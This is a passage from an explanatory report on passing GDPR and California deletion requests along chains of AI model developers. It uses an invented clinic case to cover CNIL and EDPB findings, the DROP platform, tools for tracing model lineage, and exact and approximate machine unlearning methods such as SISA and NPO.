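CNIL also considers it good practice to tell re-users about the different versions of a dataset, so that they can see when theirs is out of date. But anyone who holds both the old and new files can compare them and pick out the records that people wanted deleted. Grasshoff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers similarly reconstructed removed data by comparing a model before and after the removal. They conclude that large-scale updates may sometimes be undesirable.

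A licence can oblige re-users to carry out deletions and pass them on. For these duties to reach beyond the first re-user, the licence must also require each re-user to impose them on the next. The vendor can sue a customer that breaks its licence, but only if it discovers the breach, and it may have no contract with the customer's customer. Contract terms can also cover what the GDPR's notice duties may miss. The vendor could have forbidden the second firm to train on its answers, as OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. It could also have required the firm to delete saved answers on demand.

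A clause requiring customers to use the newest model would need a realistic grace period, because a hospital that has tested one version for safety may have good reason not to switch immediately. CNIL adds that developers should encourage holders of earlier versions to delete or replace them, and announce updates publicly so that people can see how far their requests have been carried out.

### The holder nobody has to tell

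In the invented case, the duties line up as follows.

| Handover | Duty to pass on the notice | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic to vendor | Article 28 for the recordings, Article 19 for the training copies | Article 19 applies only to what the clinic erases |
| Vendor to second firm | Article 19, for any answer that contained the patient's data | The vendor doesn't know whether any did |
| Second firm to hobbyist | Article 17(2), if the published student contains the patient's data | The firm has never heard of the patient |
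| Hobbyist to people who download the merged model | Article 17(2), on the same condition | The hobbyist hasn't heard either |

The legal chain is most likely to break between the vendor and the second firm. The vendor sold answers, not recordings or weights. Unless it can identify an answer about the patient, it has no disclosure to report, even though the student model may have learned something from the answers as a whole.

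The hobbyist could hear nothing about the request even if the clinic, the vendor and the second firm all follow the law carefully. The clinic and the vendor never supplied the hobbyist with anything. The second firm did, but its duty to pass on the request depends on the student model containing the patient's data, which the firm has no reason to suspect. A direct request from the patient would oblige the hobbyist to respond, but the patient doesn't know that the merged model exists.

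### How delays and failures add up

The controller has one month, or three with the extension, to respond to the person who made the request. Article 19 sets no time limit for telling recipients about the deletion, and a notice from another company doesn't clearly start a new one-month period for the recipient.

Suppose every organisation nevertheless treated the notice as a fresh request, used its full three months and only then passed it on. The hobbyist would receive it after nine months and finish acting on it after a year. A conscientious clinic would write to its vendor the same day, but no rule makes everyone further along the chain do the same, and people could keep downloading the old models in the meantime.

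Some notices will also get lost. If each handover succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a notice gets through n handovers with probability pⁿ. If p were 0.8 (an invented figure), the notice would reach the vendor 80% of the time, the second firm 64%, the hobbyist 51% and a person who downloaded the merged model 41%. Each handover would have to succeed about 97% of the time for the notice to get through all four 90% of the time.

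In real chains, some handovers are more likely to succeed than others. If the early handovers are covered by contracts and each succeeds 95% of the time, but the last depends on a web page notice that one downloader in ten reads, the chance that the request reaches the end of the chain is below 9%. Real chains also branch. If every holder supplied two others, four rounds would involve 30 handovers, and the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800.

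If someone contacted every holder directly, with the same 80% success rate for each, a holder's position in the chain would not affect the chance of reaching it. They would need a list of all the holders to do this.

### What European authorities found in 2025

In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle deletion requests. They contacted 7,943 controllers and received replies from 764, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The sample leans towards public bodies, and the most negligent organisations are presumably among those that didn't reply.

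Seventeen authorities found controllers with missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures. Some controllers couldn't locate all of a person's data, one assumed that emails didn't count, and others treated closing an online account as deletion. *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, adds that 85% of private organisations regularly reviewed their procedures, compared with 25% of public ones.

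The questionnaire also asked what controllers did to inform recipients, but none of the seven recurring problems in the EDPB's report concerns this. That is only weak evidence that notices reach recipients, because most of the controllers had received no deletion requests in the previous two years and so had nothing to pass on. Few may be ready for the automated notices CNIL recommends. In Bulgaria's contribution to the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), 20 of 23 controllers said they used no technical means to process requests.

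Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers wait for a new backup to overwrite the old one, at intervals that vary widely. According to Reed Smith, some have nothing in place to stop deleted data from returning when they restore a backup. The vendor could delete the patient's 40 messages, restore them from a backup after a system failure, and then train its next model on them. The EDPB says organisations that leave data in backups should keep track of deletion requests and reapply them to any restored system.

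Many controllers also anonymise data instead of deleting it. This can be lawful if nobody can identify the person afterwards, but several authorities found controllers that only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. Some large organisations used weaker methods than mid-sized ones. If the vendor replaced the patient's name with a number but kept the diagnosis, the street and the daughter's name in its training files, it would report a deletion that hadn't happened, and anyone it notified would have little reason to check.

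### California's single request to data brokers

California's general privacy law also requires businesses to pass deletion requests on, and it is more explicit than the GDPR about how. A business that accepts a request must notify its service providers and contractors to delete the data. It must also notify every third party to which it sold the data or, for targeted advertising, "shared" it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Service providers must in turn notify their own subcontractors. Under the state's regulations, a third party that receives a forwarded request must comply much as the original business must. The regulations also settle the question Article 19 leaves open, by barring a business that never set up adequate procedures from claiming disproportionate effort. The deadline is 45 days, which the business can extend once by another 45.

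California's 2023 Delete Act largely removes the need to pass deletion requests from one company to the next among data brokers, which are companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since 1 January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to all registered brokers through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026). Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August.

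*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, explains the process. The platform converts each email address, phone number or other identifier into a hash, a string of characters that is always the same for a given input but is hard to reverse. Brokers download the hashes, compare them with hashes of their own records, and delete matching people's data within 45 days. An old phone number or a misspelt name may produce no match, so people can add other identifiers, such as a vehicle identification number.

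Brokers were slow to start, with only about 30% of those registered processing requests in the first week of August, when consumers had already submitted roughly 450,000, according to agency figures cited by Safar in *California DROP Enforcement Explained*. By late November, more than 600,000 Californians were using the platform, with an average of over 200 deletions each, Smalley reported in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026).

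The penalties may explain part of the difference. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, calculates that a broker that ignored 5,000 matching requests for 45 days could owe $45 million, or $200 per request per day. The platform also replaces a process that worked badly. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a 2026 audit of 250 brokers' own request procedures, in which 43% of the brokers made it impossible for people to use all of their rights.

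Brokers report their own deletion figures. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy company's blog, points out that a broker can accurately report "Record deleted" while keeping exempt data, data it collected directly from the person, and backups it hasn't restored. Independent audits don't begin until 2028, and the agency proposed the rules for them in November. The platform has shown that one request can reach more than 600 companies within weeks, but it hasn't yet shown how much data those companies still hold.

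It also doesn't reach most models. A broker can use a hashed email address to find a row in its database, but a model's weights have no rows to match. The Delete Act requires brokers to pass deletions on to their service providers and contractors, but an AI developer that bought a broker's data is usually neither. According to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), brokers must disclose when they register whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year. Californians can therefore learn that a broker supplied such developers, but the platform doesn't forward deletion requests to those developers.

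## Finding the models built from the data

Contacting every holder directly requires a list of them, which nobody in the invented chain could write. This seems to be normal, since Grasshoff and colleagues, citing earlier work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh, report that organisations in these supply chains typically don't know of any participant more than one step away.

The term "models in the dark" refers to derived models that others can't trace. It adapts a Persian expression, "army in the dark", for contributors whom nobody sees or credits. A deletion request can arrive at any model in the chain. If the patient found the merged model first, the hobbyist could remove everything about the patient from it, but the vendor's model and the student model would not change.

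Tracing the 40 messages requires linking the patient's records to a dataset, the dataset to the models trained on it, those models to their derived models, and a model's answers to any model someone trained on those answers. Together these links would form a lineage graph, a record of which datasets and models went into which other models. No single tool establishes all of the links.

### From a person's record to a dataset

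The vendor can search its files for the patient's phone number and the dates of the calls. Searching is harder for a developer with billions of scraped web pages. CNIL describes a developer whose text collection is so large that keyword searches are very difficult. The developer could ask the person for the addresses of pages that mention them, and look those up in an index of every address it scraped. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, has such an index. This method wouldn't help the patient, whose messages were never on the web.

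People can also use their right of access to ask a controller for a copy of their data in a training set and any available information about where the data came from. If a company builds a medical imaging system from another organisation's dataset, CNIL expects it to keep the source's name and, where possible, contact details, so that it can give them to people who ask. This helps someone who has found a later holder work back towards the first. But it only works for people who know whom to ask. The vendor's research partner has a full copy of the transcripts, and the patient has no reason to write to it unless the vendor names it.

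Outsiders can search a training set only if its owner makes it public. OLMoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, compares a model's answer with the full training text of Ai2's OLMo models and shows the passages that match word for word. Ai2 can offer this because it publishes the text. The vendor can't publish its transcripts to let patients search for their own.

### From a dataset to the models trained on it

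The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain and mentions data protection rights among those it may help people exercise.

Developers must name the large public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, or, for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or the top 1,000. They don't have to identify individual works or records, which the Commission considers more than a "summary" requires. If a developer obtained a private dataset from a third party without a commercial licence from rightsholders, it must name the dataset only if its existence is already public. Otherwise a general description is enough. The summary has a section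 for data from users of the developer's own services, but that section excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, a category that comes close to describing the 40 messages.

The template is more useful for the links between models. A developer that trained on another general-purpose model's outputs has to name that model if it is on the EU market. A company that becomes the provider of a new model by modifying someone else's has to name the original and summarise the data it added. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, and a vendor that adapts a model to medical transcription probably doesn't provide one, so they probably don't cover every company in the invented chain. If they did, they would document the steps that are hardest to see.

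Companies were slow to comply. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, though the Commission could enforce it only from August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the running list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* included 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

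The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. Apertus, a Swiss public project, gets an A and an A+, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. Microsoft's Phi-4 comes last with a D and an F. Asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Blankvoort and colleagues report, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. (Microsoft had not labelled the document as an AI Act summary, so the comparison may be a little harsh.)

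Even the longer summaries omit details that a search would need. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab writes that most developers mention Common Crawl but don't say which version they used. New versions appear regularly, so nobody can check whether a particular page was in the training data. At the time, no developer had listed the websites it crawled itself, and few explained how they kept up with people's requests about their data. The first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic under California's own training data law were similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

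Voluntary schemes describe datasets in more depth. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit public datasets, traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text collections. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for the information that should accompany a dataset when one organisation passes it to another, including its source and permitted uses. If the vendor had attached such a record to the transcripts, its research partner would at least know that they came from clinics and whom to contact.

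No one can use this documentation to find a single person's record, because the summaries, audits and standards all describe whole datasets. Even with an A+ summary, people can only learn which models to ask about, and only if they already know that a listed website or dataset contains their data. The documentation doesn't narrow the search at all for the patient, whose messages are in a private dataset with no public name.

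### Genmod and the family trees of models

CNIL has built a demonstrator, Genmod, that traces how models on Hugging Face derive from one another. A user chooses a model and searches for its ancestors (the models it came from) or its descendants (the models made from it). If a model has memorised someone's data, the user can list other models that may have retained that data.

CNIL first released Genmod in November 2025 and published a faster version, with an English interface, on 26 August 2026. CNIL says a search through every generation now takes about 20 seconds on average. The most downloaded models appear first, which helps users decide whom to contact.

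The underlying data is Hugging Face's public listing of models and datasets. According to Berkouk and Charles, each row includes the uploader's pseudonym and name, the publication date, the licence and the number of downloads. Since the August version, software has rebuilt the graph from this data every week. CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, the tool's background document, describes four ways of making one model from another, which do not include distillation: fine-tuning, adapters such as LoRA add-ons, merging, and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

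*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees of models, including one that starts from Granite 3.1, a language model published by IBM. Eighteen models were made directly from it, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of those 18 had descendants, but by the fifth generation the tree contained 146 derived models, many of them by outside developers. If IBM had to remove someone's data from Granite 3.1, each of the 146 would need testing, because a model's place in the tree doesn't prove that it contains the data.

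The tree is also complete only if uploaders identify each model's parent. As Laufer and colleagues explain, Hugging Face links a model to its parent through a tag containing the parent's name, such as one beginning "base_model:finetune:". If an uploader leaves out the tag, the model appears to have no parent. A descendant search from further up the tree will then miss that model and all its descendants, even if their uploaders tagged them correctly.

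### How much of the family tree is missing

Most of these declarations are missing. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about a base model for only 25.8%, leaving about two million without it. The information was missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of models and for more than 88% of the bottom 40% by downloads.

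Some models declare no parent because they were trained from scratch, but the same researchers estimate that 99.6% of the models on the site are fine-tuned versions of others. Declared parents are also unreliable, since people often copy another model's page, including the parent it lists, or edit the page in ways that break the link.

In the most downloaded fifth, a tag is present 45.7% of the time. If that rate applied to every link and each uploader chose independently, all three links in a three-generation chain would be present less than 10% of the time. Uploaders' choices aren't really independent, since a company that publishes hundreds of models probably tags all of them or none. The figure still suggests how quickly a search can fail as the chain gets longer.

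Researchers can sometimes work out how a model was derived from the files published with it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, and more than half of the models didn't state how they were derived. Almost every model comes with a configuration file, a list of settings that software needs to load it, and people tend to remove some settings and add others when they adapt a model. The researchers trained a program to guess the missing method from the names of these settings and the model's tags. This increased the number of chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788 and showed that many merges that had looked isolated were part of longer sequences.

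This is useful for a deletion request because the way a model was derived affects how much of the data is likely to survive in it. A quantised copy should keep nearly everything, while a merge may dilute it. But the program only fills in how a model came from a known parent, so it doesn't find parents that nobody declared.

Guessing a model's parent is harder. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests this on 2,055 derived models, nearly all of them fine-tuned, whose parents are known but hidden from the program. A method that learns from the pattern of other links on the site got the parent right with its first choice 44.2% of the time. A much cruder method, which takes the first model mentioned in the description on the model's page, was right 54.2% of the time. But the cruder method only works if the uploader mentioned the parent, which someone who wants to hide a model's origin presumably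 won't do.

### Inferring descent from the weights

A model's weights are harder to fake. Training normally begins from random numbers, so models with separate random starting points have weights that don't line up, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of the model it came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference as the basis for a statistical test. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every pair that shared an origin, even where one of the models had gone through a lot of further training.

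Comparing weights is far more accurate than reading descriptions, but it requires both sets of weights, and comparing whole models is slow. One simple measure counts the bits that differ between two files. Lan and colleagues point out that this means reading every byte of both, and that the work grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing every pair of repositories on Hugging Face would take about 3.8 trillion comparisons. Looking for the relatives of one model takes one comparison per repository, which is still 2.75 million. Their system, TensorDex, makes a small fingerprint of each block of weights and compares the fingerprints instead. They built it to save storage space, but something similar could shorten the list of models to check.

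However, a model's closest relative is often a sibling or cousin, so closeness doesn't identify the parent. For five variants of a Qwen model, storing each as its differences from the original base model saved 29% of the space, while using the closest available relative saved 47%. The patient's messages entered the family when the vendor fine-tuned the open-weight model, so the open-weight model itself and its thousands of other descendants never had them. A test for membership in the family would therefore mostly produce false alarms. An investigator would have to show that a model came from the vendor's version, and the vendor keeps those weights private.

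Merging makes the comparison harder still. Suppose two models were fine-tuned from the same base, and each moved a distance d from it in unrelated (perpendicular) directions. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two changes, the average of the models differs from the base by (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2 and from the first parent by (Δ₂ − Δ₁)/2. Both differences have length d/√2, or about 0.71d. The merged model is therefore as far from its parents as from the base, so distance alone can't show which models went into it. Someone could detect the first parent's contribution by comparing the direction of the changes, but only if they already had a reason to test that model.

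### Recognising a model from its answers

When one firm trains a model on the answers of another firm's model, the two models needn't share any weights. An investigator could look for odd phrases or mistakes that appear in both, but finding them would be weak evidence. Text written by popular models is all over the web, so a developer can unintentionally train a model that repeats those models' phrases and mistakes.

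A model's seller can prepare better evidence by adding a watermark to the model's text, a slight bias in word choice that readers can't see but software with a secret key can detect. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of this bias. With access to that model's weights, they could detect the trace even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a false alarm rate below one in 100,000.

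So a vendor can sometimes detect undisclosed distillation, but it would have to watermark its answers before selling them, then suspect the student model and test it. A positive result would show that the second firm had trained on the vendor's answers, but not whether the student model had learned anything about the patient from them.

### Where the trail of the 40 messages ends

In the invented case, each tool stops at a different place.

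| Link | What might establish it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The messages to the vendor's training set | The vendor's own search | Nobody outside the vendor can search a private dataset |
| The training set to the vendor's model | The EU training summary | The vendor probably doesn't have to publish one, and wouldn't have to name the dataset |
| The open-weight model to the vendor's model | Genmod, or a comparison of weights | The vendor never published its model |
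| The vendor's model to the student | A watermark | The vendor didn't add one, and the second firm hasn't disclosed the distillation |
| The student to the merged model | Genmod | The hobbyist may not have named the student as a parent |

A descendant search in Genmod from the original open-weight model could return thousands of models that never had the patient's data, and it would miss the vendor's model. The student might appear if the second firm built it from a published model, but it would be listed as a descendant of that model, with no link to the vendor. An ancestor search on the merged model could lead back to the student if the hobbyist filled in the tags. It would not continue to the vendor's model, because the second firm bought that model's answers through a private account.

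The missing information exists. The vendor knows who its customers are, and the second firm knows which model generated its training text. A data protection authority can order companies to hand over information like this, but a patient can't, and the public tools are no substitute for that information.

### The case against keeping better records

One remedy would be to require every company to record whose data went into what. But a register connecting named patients to recordings, training runs and customers would be a new collection of sensitive data and a tempting target for theft. It would also conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which lets controllers keep only the personal data they need for their purpose. Removing names before training protects patients from leaks but makes it harder for the vendor to find their messages later.

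CNIL generally prioritises data minimisation, so it doesn't require developers to keep names just to answer later requests. If a person sends extra information to help the search, the controller may use it only to handle the request. CNIL wants a case-by-case judgement of what records of the data's origin are reasonable to keep.

CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a draft for consultation, would have required developers who scrape the web to keep the address of every page they use. Under the final guidance of January 2026, the GDPR doesn't require that much detail, as long as the developer documents its sources well enough to respect people's rights. The draft rule seems preferable for ordinary public pages. A list of addresses adds fairly little to what anyone can already see, and without one a person may have no practical way to show that a developer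 used a particular page. The rule wouldn't help with private recordings, which have no web address.

Berkouk and Charles treat each row of Genmod's own source data as personal data about whoever uploaded the model, and uploaders can object or ask for deletion. Deleting a model's row could also remove the path in the graph between the models above and below it.

But the conflict is limited, because most of the links can be recorded without identifying the patient. A record doesn't need names to show that a certain batch of transcripts went into version 3 of the vendor's model, that the student model was trained on the vendor's answers, or which models were merged to make another. Companies may have commercial reasons for keeping such records private, but data minimisation is seldom a reason to do so.

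Only the first link, from the person to the record, requires identifying information, and the vendor needn't hold all of it. The clinic could give each message a random number and keep the list that connects numbers to patients, perhaps with the medical file. The vendor would store each number with its transcript. To pass on a deletion request, the clinic would send 40 numbers and no name. These numbers would still count as personal data, because the clinic can connect them to a patient, but a thief who broke into the vendor's files would learn less from them than from names or phone numbers. The clinic would have to send the numbers before deleting its list, or nobody could find the messages again.

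## Removing the data's influence from a single model

Suppose the clinic sends the vendor the 40 numbers and the vendor finds all 40 transcripts. The vendor can delete the files in minutes, but deleting them doesn't change the model it trained on them. The vendor has four broad choices for the model.

| Choice | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the 40 messages | A complete training run | The messages played no part in the new model |
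| Retrain only from the affected part | Preparation before the original training, and sometimes accuracy | The same, if the preparation was done properly |
| Adjust the existing weights | Usually much less computing than retraining | None, for nearly all methods that work on language models |
| Filter the outputs | Little computing, but constant upkeep | None about the weights |

### What exact unlearning means

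The full training set, D, consists of the forget set, F, and the remaining records, R. F contains the records whose influence the vendor wants to remove, which here are the patient's 40 transcripts. R contains everyone else's transcripts.

Training involves chance, because the program shuffles the records and often starts from random numbers. Two runs on the same data therefore give different weights, and it would make no sense to demand that the vendor reproduce "the" model it would have had without the patient. The definition compares probabilities instead. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call an unlearning procedure exact if, for every D and F,

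ℒ(Unlearn(Θ_D, F)) = ℒ(Train(R))

where Θ_D is the model trained on everything and ℒ is the probability distribution over the models that a procedure can produce. In words, the vendor's procedure must be exactly as likely to produce any given model as training without the 40 messages would have been.

The standard predates large language models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) used essentially the same definition and noted that different datasets can produce the same weights, while the same dataset can produce different ones. The weights alone therefore can't establish the guarantee, which has to come from how the model was made.

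The definition also rules out even a small remaining effect. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single record can change the result, therefore doesn't meet it. As Bourtoule and colleagues explain, that limit is always above zero, because a model on which no record had any effect would have learned nothing. A vendor that trained this way would have made leaks less likely, but would still need to remove the record's remaining influence to meet the definition.

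### Retraining without the records

Retraining on R meets the definition automatically. The vendor would only have to repeat its own fine-tuning, but retraining the open-weight model would be an enormous job for its developer. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls retraining "computationally prohibitive" for modern language models. Developers can handle many deletion requests in one run, but they still discard all the earlier training each time.

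Even a model perfectly retrained without the deleted data may output the same information. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number has still seen many others, and could produce that number by generalising from them. They also describe a user who types in what they know about a person and gets back a correct guess about that person's health, because the model learned from similar people.

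The same could happen here if a pharmacist left the clinic a message about the patient's prescription. That message would be in R, and the retrained model might learn the diagnosis from it. Exact unlearning would still have succeeded, because it guarantees only that the 40 messages had no influence on the model. If the patient wanted the model never to mention the diagnosis, the vendor would have to take additional measures.

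### SISA: confining each record to one part

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to give the same guarantee for less work. The developer has to set it up before training:

1. Divide the training set at random into separate groups, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the model's state (a checkpoint) before each new slice.
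4. To answer a query, run all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain the record and deletes the record. The developer then restores that shard's model to the last checkpoint before training on that slice and retrains from there. The developer can keep the other shards' models because they were not trained on the record.

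With 10 shards, removing one record means retraining one model on a tenth of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as records accumulate. Each shard has a 90% chance of escaping any one randomly placed record, so it escapes 20 of them with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The expected number of shards to retrain is

10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8

and most of the saving is gone. The patient's 40 messages alone, scattered at random, would touch about 9.9 of the 10 shards.

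The vendor could avoid this by putting all of one patient's messages in the same shard, but it would need to know before training which messages belong to the same patient. If each message has its own random number, the vendor can't tell, so the clinic would have to supply a code for each patient instead. Even then, deletion requests from 20 patients in the same month would affect an average of 8.8 shards.

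Handling those 20 requests one at a time doesn't help. Each would mean retraining one shard, which holds a tenth of the data, so all 20 would take twice as much work as retraining every shard once.

Slicing adds a smaller gain. Removing a record from the last slice takes little retraining, but removing one from the first slice means retraining on the whole shard. For the same total training time, the average speed-up from slicing can't exceed 1.5 times, however many checkpoints the developer saves.

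In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, using 20 shards of 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, with less than two percentage points of accuracy lost. On ImageNet, a much harder image task with 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster. The share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses also fell by 19 points, because each model had too few examples of each category. On a smaller task with 10 shards, starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the accuracy loss to below one point. Sharding stopped helping once there were more than about three requests per shard.

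These were all classifiers, which choose one label from a list. If a language model were split into 10 parts, all 10 would have to run for every token, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) dismisses methods such as SISA as far too resource-intensive for modern language models. That seems right for a model trained from scratch, but less so for the vendor's model. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes later work that trains small add-ons instead of whole models. The vendor could keep one frozen copy of the open-weight model, which was not trained on the patient's messages, and train a LoRA add-on for each shard.

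*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that avoids retraining for most requests. The system builds a basic model from a small random sample of the data, typically 0.5%, and uses a fixed rule to sort similar inputs into the same bins. Each bin stores only sums and counts of the basic model's errors, which the system uses to correct its predictions. To delete a record, the system subtracts that record's contribution from the totals. It needs to rebuild only if the record was in the small sample.

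On 11 of 15 datasets, one version came within two points of SISA's accuracy, and on tasks with few categories it was 4 to 483 times faster on average. But that version removes only a record's label, and the input still affects the bins. In the patient's case, the input is the message, so removing only the label would not be enough. A stricter version removes both but loses more accuracy. Neither version generates text.

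### Replaying the training run

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, keeps ordinary training and records it in enough detail to run it again without the deleted records. For each small batch of text that the program processes, the log has to contain:

- which records were in it, and in what order;
- the seed for the random number generator;
- the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the program makes;
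- which update of the weights the batch contributed to, and whether it completed that update.

The developer must also save checkpoints that include the optimiser state, the running averages that the training program uses to calculate the next adjustment. To remove the 40 messages, the vendor would find the first update that used one of them and load the last checkpoint from before it. It would then repeat every later step with the original seeds and settings, replacing each of the messages with a blank that contributes nothing.

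For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, while a single checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes. After the replay, all 2,775,208,960 weights and the optimiser state matched, bit for bit, those from a separate run with the deleted records blanked out. Abdullah X got the same result with a 160-million-weight model and with Llama 3.2 1B, after removing 400 of 4,000 training examples. The replay and the separate run shared most of their code, so comparing them might not reveal a mistake in that code.

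"Exact" here means exact relative to one recorded run. If the vendor closed the gaps and packed the remaining messages into new batches, it would get different weights from the same data. Both models are reasonable versions of "the model without the patient", and the vendor should say which one it means.

The method saves little time when the records are scattered. To remove m randomly placed records from a single pass through the data, the vendor must repeat on average about m/(m + 1) of the run, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. That is half the run for one record, 95% for 20 and 98% for 40. The share is larger with several passes, because every record appears in the first one. With three passes, removing even a single record means repeating an average of five sixths of the training. In the largest test, which removed a random 5% of the records, the replay took 52 minutes, compared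 with 53 for the original run.

Every test used one processor, handled a single round of deletions, and continued the training of an existing model. Large developers train on thousands of processors, where the order of arithmetic operations is much harder to reproduce. The method also works only if the developer logged the model's training. A vendor that didn't keep logs can usually get the same guarantee by fine-tuning the open-weight model again without the deleted data, at about the same cost.

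### Adjusting the weights instead

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and changes it until it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Formally, Yoon, Jun and No replace the equals sign in the definition with a tolerance τ:

Dist(ℒ(Unlearn(Θ_D, F)), ℒ(Train(R))) ≤ τ

Dist can measure the difference between weights or between behaviour. One strict version requires that, for any set S of possible models, the two procedures produce a model in S with nearly the same probability:

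Pr[Unlearn(Θ_D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(R) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Some methods have been proven to meet such a bound, but mostly for simple models. Several need a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of weights, which would mean 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Methods for large language models generally lack such a proof.

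Most of these methods build on gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent runs the adjustment backwards on the forget set. If P_θ(y | p) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to text y after prompt p, the method minimises

L_GA(θ) = average over F of log P_θ(y | p)

Gradient ascent removes a text's influence by lowering the log-probability the model assigns to it, which has no lower limit. Halving the probability reduces its logarithm by the same amount whether the probability was 80% or one in a billion, so the method keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's general ability soon collapsed and its answers turned to gibberish. Developers often add a second term to the training objective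 that rewards good predictions on the retained data, which slows the damage.

Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), comes from a way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the forget set as worse answers with no better ones to go with them. If P₀ is the probability under the original model, it minimises

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (P_θ(y | p) / P₀(y | p))^β)

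where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its adjustment for each text equals the gradient ascent adjustment multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio P_θ/P₀. At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 1, once the text has become 100 times less probable the multiplier is about 0.02, and the method has nearly stopped pushing. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

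Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. NPO gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the training data, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth. NPO is clearly the better method, but its loss function, like gradient ascent's, pushes the probability of the forget set down from its starting value. Neither loss function has a term for what that probability would have been if the model had never seen the data.

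### Why ascent can miss its target

Suppose one of the patient's messages begins, "Hello, I'd like to order my repeat prescription." A model retrained without the patient's messages would still predict that sentence easily, because thousands of other patients write it. Gradient ascent on the patient's messages makes the sentence improbable, which moves the model away from the retrained one.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise for forget sets chosen at random. To a model trained without them, the forgotten records are just new examples of the same kind, so it should do as well on them as on any test data. The probability that its accuracy on the two differs by at least ε is at most

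2 × exp(−2 × |F| × ε²)

where |F| is the number of forgotten records. For 1,000 records, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. A method that "succeeds" by making the model fail on those 1,000 records has therefore almost certainly overshot. For 40 records the bound is much looser, and rules out only gaps of around 25 points with the same confidence. The patient's messages also aren't a random sample, since they share a voice, a street and a diagnosis.

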